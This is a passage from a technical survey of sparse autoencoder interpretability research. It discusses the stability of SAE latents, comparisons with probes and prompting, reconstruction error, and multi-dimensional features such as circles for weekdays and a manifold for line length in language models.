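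The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the underlying features. It does not show that SAEs on language models fail this badly, because the test was demanding. It used a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and none of the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, and without nesting, about eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions. It also counted a latent as active at any value above 10⁻⁸, so faint activity inflates the density figures. The lack of merging is not evidence against absorption, because a latent has to follow a feature fairly closely before it can absorb another.

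Automatic descriptions have a different weakness, which is that they can score well even when the network has learned nothing about language. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents still received plausible descriptions, and the usual automatic scores did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. A random network still turns each word into its own characteristic vector, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and "active on the word *tomorrow*" is an accurate description. The score reflects regularities in the text, whether or not the network uses them.

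Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this comparison with GPT-2 and found that stability across seeds does distinguish the real model from the random version. SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large set of stable latents over a wide range of matching thresholds. On the random version, the stable share fell sharply, although many of the descriptions still scored well. Measuring stability therefore adds useful evidence that descriptions alone do not provide.

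If the automatic scores are unreliable, researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size and sparsity partly by checking whether the latents look sensible. Their own expectations then influence the method, which weakens the claim that SAEs work without supervision. Disentanglement researchers had the same problem when they trained models without labels but needed labels to choose among them.

### Are dictionaries useful?

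In 2024, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration persuaded many people that SAEs would be a good way to control models, but it did not compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking the model to talk about the bridge. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for many concepts. Prompting steered the models better than any of the methods that edit activations, and SAEs were not competitive even with the other methods of that type. Simple baselines also beat SAEs at detecting whether a concept was present.

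There is good reason to expect SAEs to have trouble with detection. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they cannot contain information that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some. A linear probe on the original vector can use any direction. The latents could still help if labelled examples were scarce or misleading, because a short list of meaningful directions might help the probe find the right one.

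Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on data that were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. SAE probes did better than ordinary methods on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. SAEs can also require far more compute. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, while training a linear probe takes almost none.

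By December 2025, Neel Nanda, who co-authored the study on canonical units, was leading a call for "pragmatic" interpretability, which would judge methods by progress on concrete problems rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models. A reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, still defends SAEs on that benchmark.

The better defence of SAEs is that these comparisons all begin with a concept somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so it cannot be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE can produce thousands of candidates for a person to look through.

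*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find where language models differ in performance. It takes a vector representing each word in context, attaches the probabilities that the models gave to that word, and trains the SAE on the result. A latent can then correspond to a specific kind of context in which one model predicts better than another, without anyone having to guess that kind of context beforehand.

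These problems matter less for discovery. If a training run with a given seed doesn't learn a latent, the researcher misses one idea. Researchers can test the ideas they do find on new text without the SAE, so it doesn't matter much whether a latent is a canonical unit. Discovery with SAEs still needs a fair comparison with other methods, such as asking a language model to read the data and propose hypotheses.

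The same problems are serious for anyone who needs a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could use such a list to verify that a model will never lie. If a dictionary trained with a second seed contains many latents that the first one missed, failing to find a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

Disentanglement research reached a similar position. Disentangled representations gave no reliable advantage on simple prediction tasks, but they helped networks learn to solve abstract visual puzzles from fewer examples. In both fields, the expected benefits are now limited to particular uses, and each use needs its own evidence.

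### Problems with no earlier counterpart

Some difficulties are new, such as choosing the dictionary's size. Training a beta-VAE roughly settled how many latents it used. Given ten latents and pictures of simple shapes, one model used five and left the others as noise. Extra latents in an SAE, unless they die during training, pick up rarer concepts or divide existing ones more finely, so the dictionary has no natural size. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task, which is practical but leaves the choice to the researcher.

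An SAE also has to describe a particular network, and the text used to train it may not suit that network. Cho and colleagues argue that outside text can differ in part from what the model was trained on, and report that SAEs trained on text generated by the model learn more similar features across seeds. A VAE has no such mismatch because it is meant to recover the factors of its own training images.

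The most important new difficulty is that an SAE's errors change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When researchers put an SAE's reconstruction back into a language model, every later layer computes from the altered activations, so an explanation in terms of the latents describes a slightly different and less capable model. Beta-VAEs did not have this problem, because a bad reconstruction was only a blurry image that nothing else depended on.

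Larger dictionaries reduce this error slowly. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a GPT-2 layer's contribution to prediction survives when the reconstruction replaces its activations. With zeroed activations as the baseline, a dictionary of 768 latents preserved 91.5% and one of 49,152 preserved 97.8%, so 64 times as many latents removed about three quarters of the remaining loss. The figures fall to 87.6% and 96.7% if the baseline instead replaces the activations with their average, which does less harm than zeros.

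An explanation that ignores the remaining few per cent may still be roughly right if the error is spread evenly over everything the model does, but if the error is concentrated in one rare ability, the explanation may leave out most of what makes that ability work. Edits like those of Cunningham and colleagues avoid damaging such an ability by leaving the unexplained part of the activation in place, but that part still contributes to the output.

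## Is a feature always a single direction?

No, some properties need several numbers, and an angle is the simplest example. Language models represent days, months and the length of a line of text with several coordinates each, and some small recurrent networks encode the order of a sequence in the sizes of vectors instead of their directions. A dictionary of single directions can still reconstruct a circle or a curve, but it divides the shape among many latents, each of which can look like a separate concept. Nobody knows how common such features are.

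### An angle needs two numbers

Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same, but on a scale from 0 to 360 they are 358 apart. Representing an angle by its cosine and sine avoids this jump, as beta-VAE's two rotation latents do. The two values place the angle on a circle, where 359 degrees is at (0.9998, −0.0175) and 1 degree is at (0.9998, 0.0175), 0.035 apart.

Most methods and scores still assumed one latent per factor. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed a definition without that assumption. It starts from *symmetry transformations*, which change one aspect of the world and leave the others unchanged. In the paper's example, an object on a grid can move horizontally or vertically, wrapping around at the edges, or change hue around a color circle. These transformations form a *group*, meaning that we can combine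 any two and undo any one. The group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it divides into subspaces and each subgroup changes only its own subspace.

The definition allows a subspace to have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes. A stricter version, *linear* disentanglement, also requires each transformation to act as a matrix. With *N* hues, hue number *c* can be represented by the pair (cos(2π*c*/*N*), sin(2π*c*/*N*)), and one step rotates the pair by 360/*N* degrees from any starting hue. The grid world takes six numbers, two for each subgroup. When Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE on such a world, it used one latent for each kind of change and did not preserve the cycles. Its code was approximately disentangled but not linear.

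Some separations that sound natural are impossible under this definition. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotations in three dimensions therefore do not split into three independent subgroups, one for each axis, and have to share one subspace.

The definition does not avoid the impossibility theorem, because it takes the split into subgroups as given. The same group may also split in ways that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the natural split by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that learning such representations requires this interaction.

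### Circles for days and months

Any two directions span a plane, so researchers need a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and features for different dog breeds are never active together. A point on a unit circle fits neither case. If its horizontal coordinate is 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, and if the horizontal is 0, the vertical must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

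"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

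To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, and GPT-2 got 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a model can have them and still be unable to do this arithmetic.

They then edited the activations of Mistral and Llama. They found a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle, replaced one day's point with another's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for the day word. The plane evidently encodes the day, and other directions could not have caused the change because the edit had set them to their averages.

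The experiment does not show that the models add by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The addition relies on features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. A feature that repeats every 5 or 10 numbers would normally need both a sine and a cosine, so the model may still add using circles other than the circle of months.

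### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also found that the representation of "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle of days might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that interpretation. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

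In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation for the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. At a late layer the change was smoother, which may explain why other researchers who steered close to the output had reported a continuous effect. Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that expressed doubt between two days, and these moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states. Part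 of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

If the days are separate states, the circle is less clearly a single feature. Seven mutually exclusive states resemble the dog breeds in Engels and colleagues' definition, although a plane has too few dimensions to give each state its own axis. Correlations in the training data can also arrange features in a circle. The circle may therefore be seven ordinary features in superposition, with similar directions for neighbouring days.

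### Counting characters along a curve

The length of a line of text is a better candidate for a continuous feature, because ordinary text has lines of every length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to keep track of the number of characters since the last break.

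The average activations for values of this count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Researchers call a curved, low-dimensional shape of this kind a *manifold*. A linear probe predicts the count with an *R²* of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the count is a single direction. A probe would also do well on a spiral staircase, where height alone is enough to tell how far someone has climbed.

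Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one example with 42 characters on the line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

They explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up too much of the space, while a single direction would make the counts too hard to tell apart. The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset, which makes the dot product of the two representations large when the end of the line is a certain distance away.

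Gurnee and colleagues' sparse dictionary represents the same curve with ten latents. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and latents for higher counts have wider ranges. Only two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. They regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say the latents impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one mechanism into many small interactions.

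### What single directions do to a circle

A sparsity penalty encourages this kind of fragmentation. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has non-negative latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. The exact code with the lowest L1 penalty uses the two latents nearest the hue, or one if the hue lies on that latent's direction. With four latents, a hue halfway between two of them activates each at 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41, while a hue on a latent's direction has a penalty of 1. The table gives the average penalty over all hues.

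| Latents | Range over which each is active | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 36 | 20° | 1.003 |

Every row reconstructs the circle perfectly, but adding latents always lowers the sparsity penalty. The reduction shrinks quickly, so in a dictionary of limited size the next latent will eventually be more useful for representing another concept. With eight latents, a researcher might label them "orange", "green" and so on, and count eight concepts where the network has one. The result resembles feature splitting, but the boundaries between the latents are arbitrary, because rotating all eight by 10 degrees would give an equally good dictionary.

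Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this *shattering* from two other outcomes. In *compact capture*, a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole shape. In *dilution*, many redundant latents cover it in changing, overlapping combinations. When they tested SAEs on artificial 128-dimensional data made from known shapes, capture worked best with about four active latents per input, while fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. In real language models, they mostly found a fragmented mixture that they classify as dilution.

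Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some disappointing results with SAEs. In their account, dictionaries vary between seeds because many sets of latents can cover the same curve, and steering with one latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example, in which latents for features in a plane rarely reappeared, supports the explanation of seed variation in principle. Neither study shows how many of the unstable latents in a language model belong to curved features.

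### Dictionaries of groups

Several papers from 2026 change the dictionary so that a feature can have more than one dimension. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces *block-sparse featurizers*, which divide the latents into small blocks and approximate an activation as

*x* ≈ *z₁D₁* + *z₂D₂* + …,

where each *D* is a set of a few directions and each *z* is a short list of coordinates. One way to make the code sparse is to keep only the blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length ‖*z*‖ and set the rest to zero.

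A block with two perpendicular directions can represent the hue circle with the coordinates (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), whose length is 1 for every hue. Two latents in a block are therefore more efficient than 36 separate ones, and dividing the circle further brings no gain. The coordinates must be able to take negative values, since a ReLU would restrict this block to a quarter of the circle. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) points out that a whole colour circle can then activate as one unit.

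The rule for selecting blocks uses only each block's length, so rotating the axes inside a block doesn't affect the selection. The method therefore finds a plane but no particular axes within it, and Higgins and colleagues' definition requires only the plane. This suits a circular feature, but if a block contains two separate features that often occur together, the rule cannot separate them, and the ambiguity of rotated factors recurs within the block.

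Researchers also have to choose the size of the blocks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets a block use fewer dimensions than it has, and claims to prove that the best solution recovers the subspace of a multidimensional feature. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses polynomials instead of blocks. For example, *u*² + *v*² has the same value at every point of a circle, so a single quadratic latent could detect the whole circle. Matryoshka SAEs also group latents, but by how general they are, and each latent still has a single direction.

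### Codes that depend on size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that departs further from the linear picture. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. A GRU is a network that reads one item at a time and stores what it has read in a single vector. The smallest networks gave a symbol the same direction wherever it appeared and used the magnitude along that direction to record the symbol's position.

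Suppose symbol A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the first symbol in a sequence has strength 1 and the second 0.1. The four possible sequences are then:

- AB: (1, 0.1)
- BA: (0.1, 1)
- AA: (1.1, 0)
- BB: (0, 1.1)

No weighted sum can detect whether the second symbol is B. The sum would have to be higher for AB than for BA, which requires a larger weight on the first number, and higher for BB than for AA, which requires a larger weight on the second. The network can still recover the sequence by reading the strongest symbol and subtracting it. From (1, 0.1) it reads A, which leaves (0, 0.1), and then reads B. The researchers call these encodings *onion representations* because the network peels off one layer at a time.

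They tested this by editing the stored vector to replace one symbol with another. In networks with 64 units, adding the difference between the two symbols' directions, scaled to suit the position, produced the right sequence 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked in these networks, but they worked 91% of the time with 512 units and always with 1,024. Small networks may use a vector's size to encode position because they lack room for separate representations of all 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions. The scaled edits also worked about 95% of the time in the large networks, so their success alone does not prove that a network relies on an onion code.

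Such a code suits a task that always reads the symbols in order, but it cannot give direct access to a later symbol, such as the fifth. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise in large language models, which also have to fit many features into limited space.

### Are circles and curves still made of directions?

Circles and curves are still linear in one sense. Every point on the hue circle is cos *θ* times one direction plus sin *θ* times another, and the curve for line length lies in a six-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues agree, and say their circles are non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension. Olah has argued that the additive part of the linear representation hypothesis matters more than the claim that each feature has one dimension. On that view, circles and curves refine the hypothesis, and only codes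 like the onion contradict it.

A sum of directions can describe a network's activations correctly but still be a poor guide to what the network represents. For example, if one direction gives only the cosine of an angle, its value is the same for 60 degrees and 300 degrees. The choice between one curved feature and several straight ones depends on whether the points in between occur in practice and affect the output as intermediate values should. Days of the week did badly on this test, but line length does better because ordinary text contains all the counts and attention heads compare positions along the curve.

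Such features may also be rare. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found few that they could interpret as multidimensional. The circles for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 by the team's measure of irreducibility, but the team could not tell whether the other high-ranking groups were meaningless, had more than two dimensions or were simply hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues show curved representations of age, temperature and colour, but they chose these concepts because each varies continuously, so their examples do not indicate what share of a model's features are curved.
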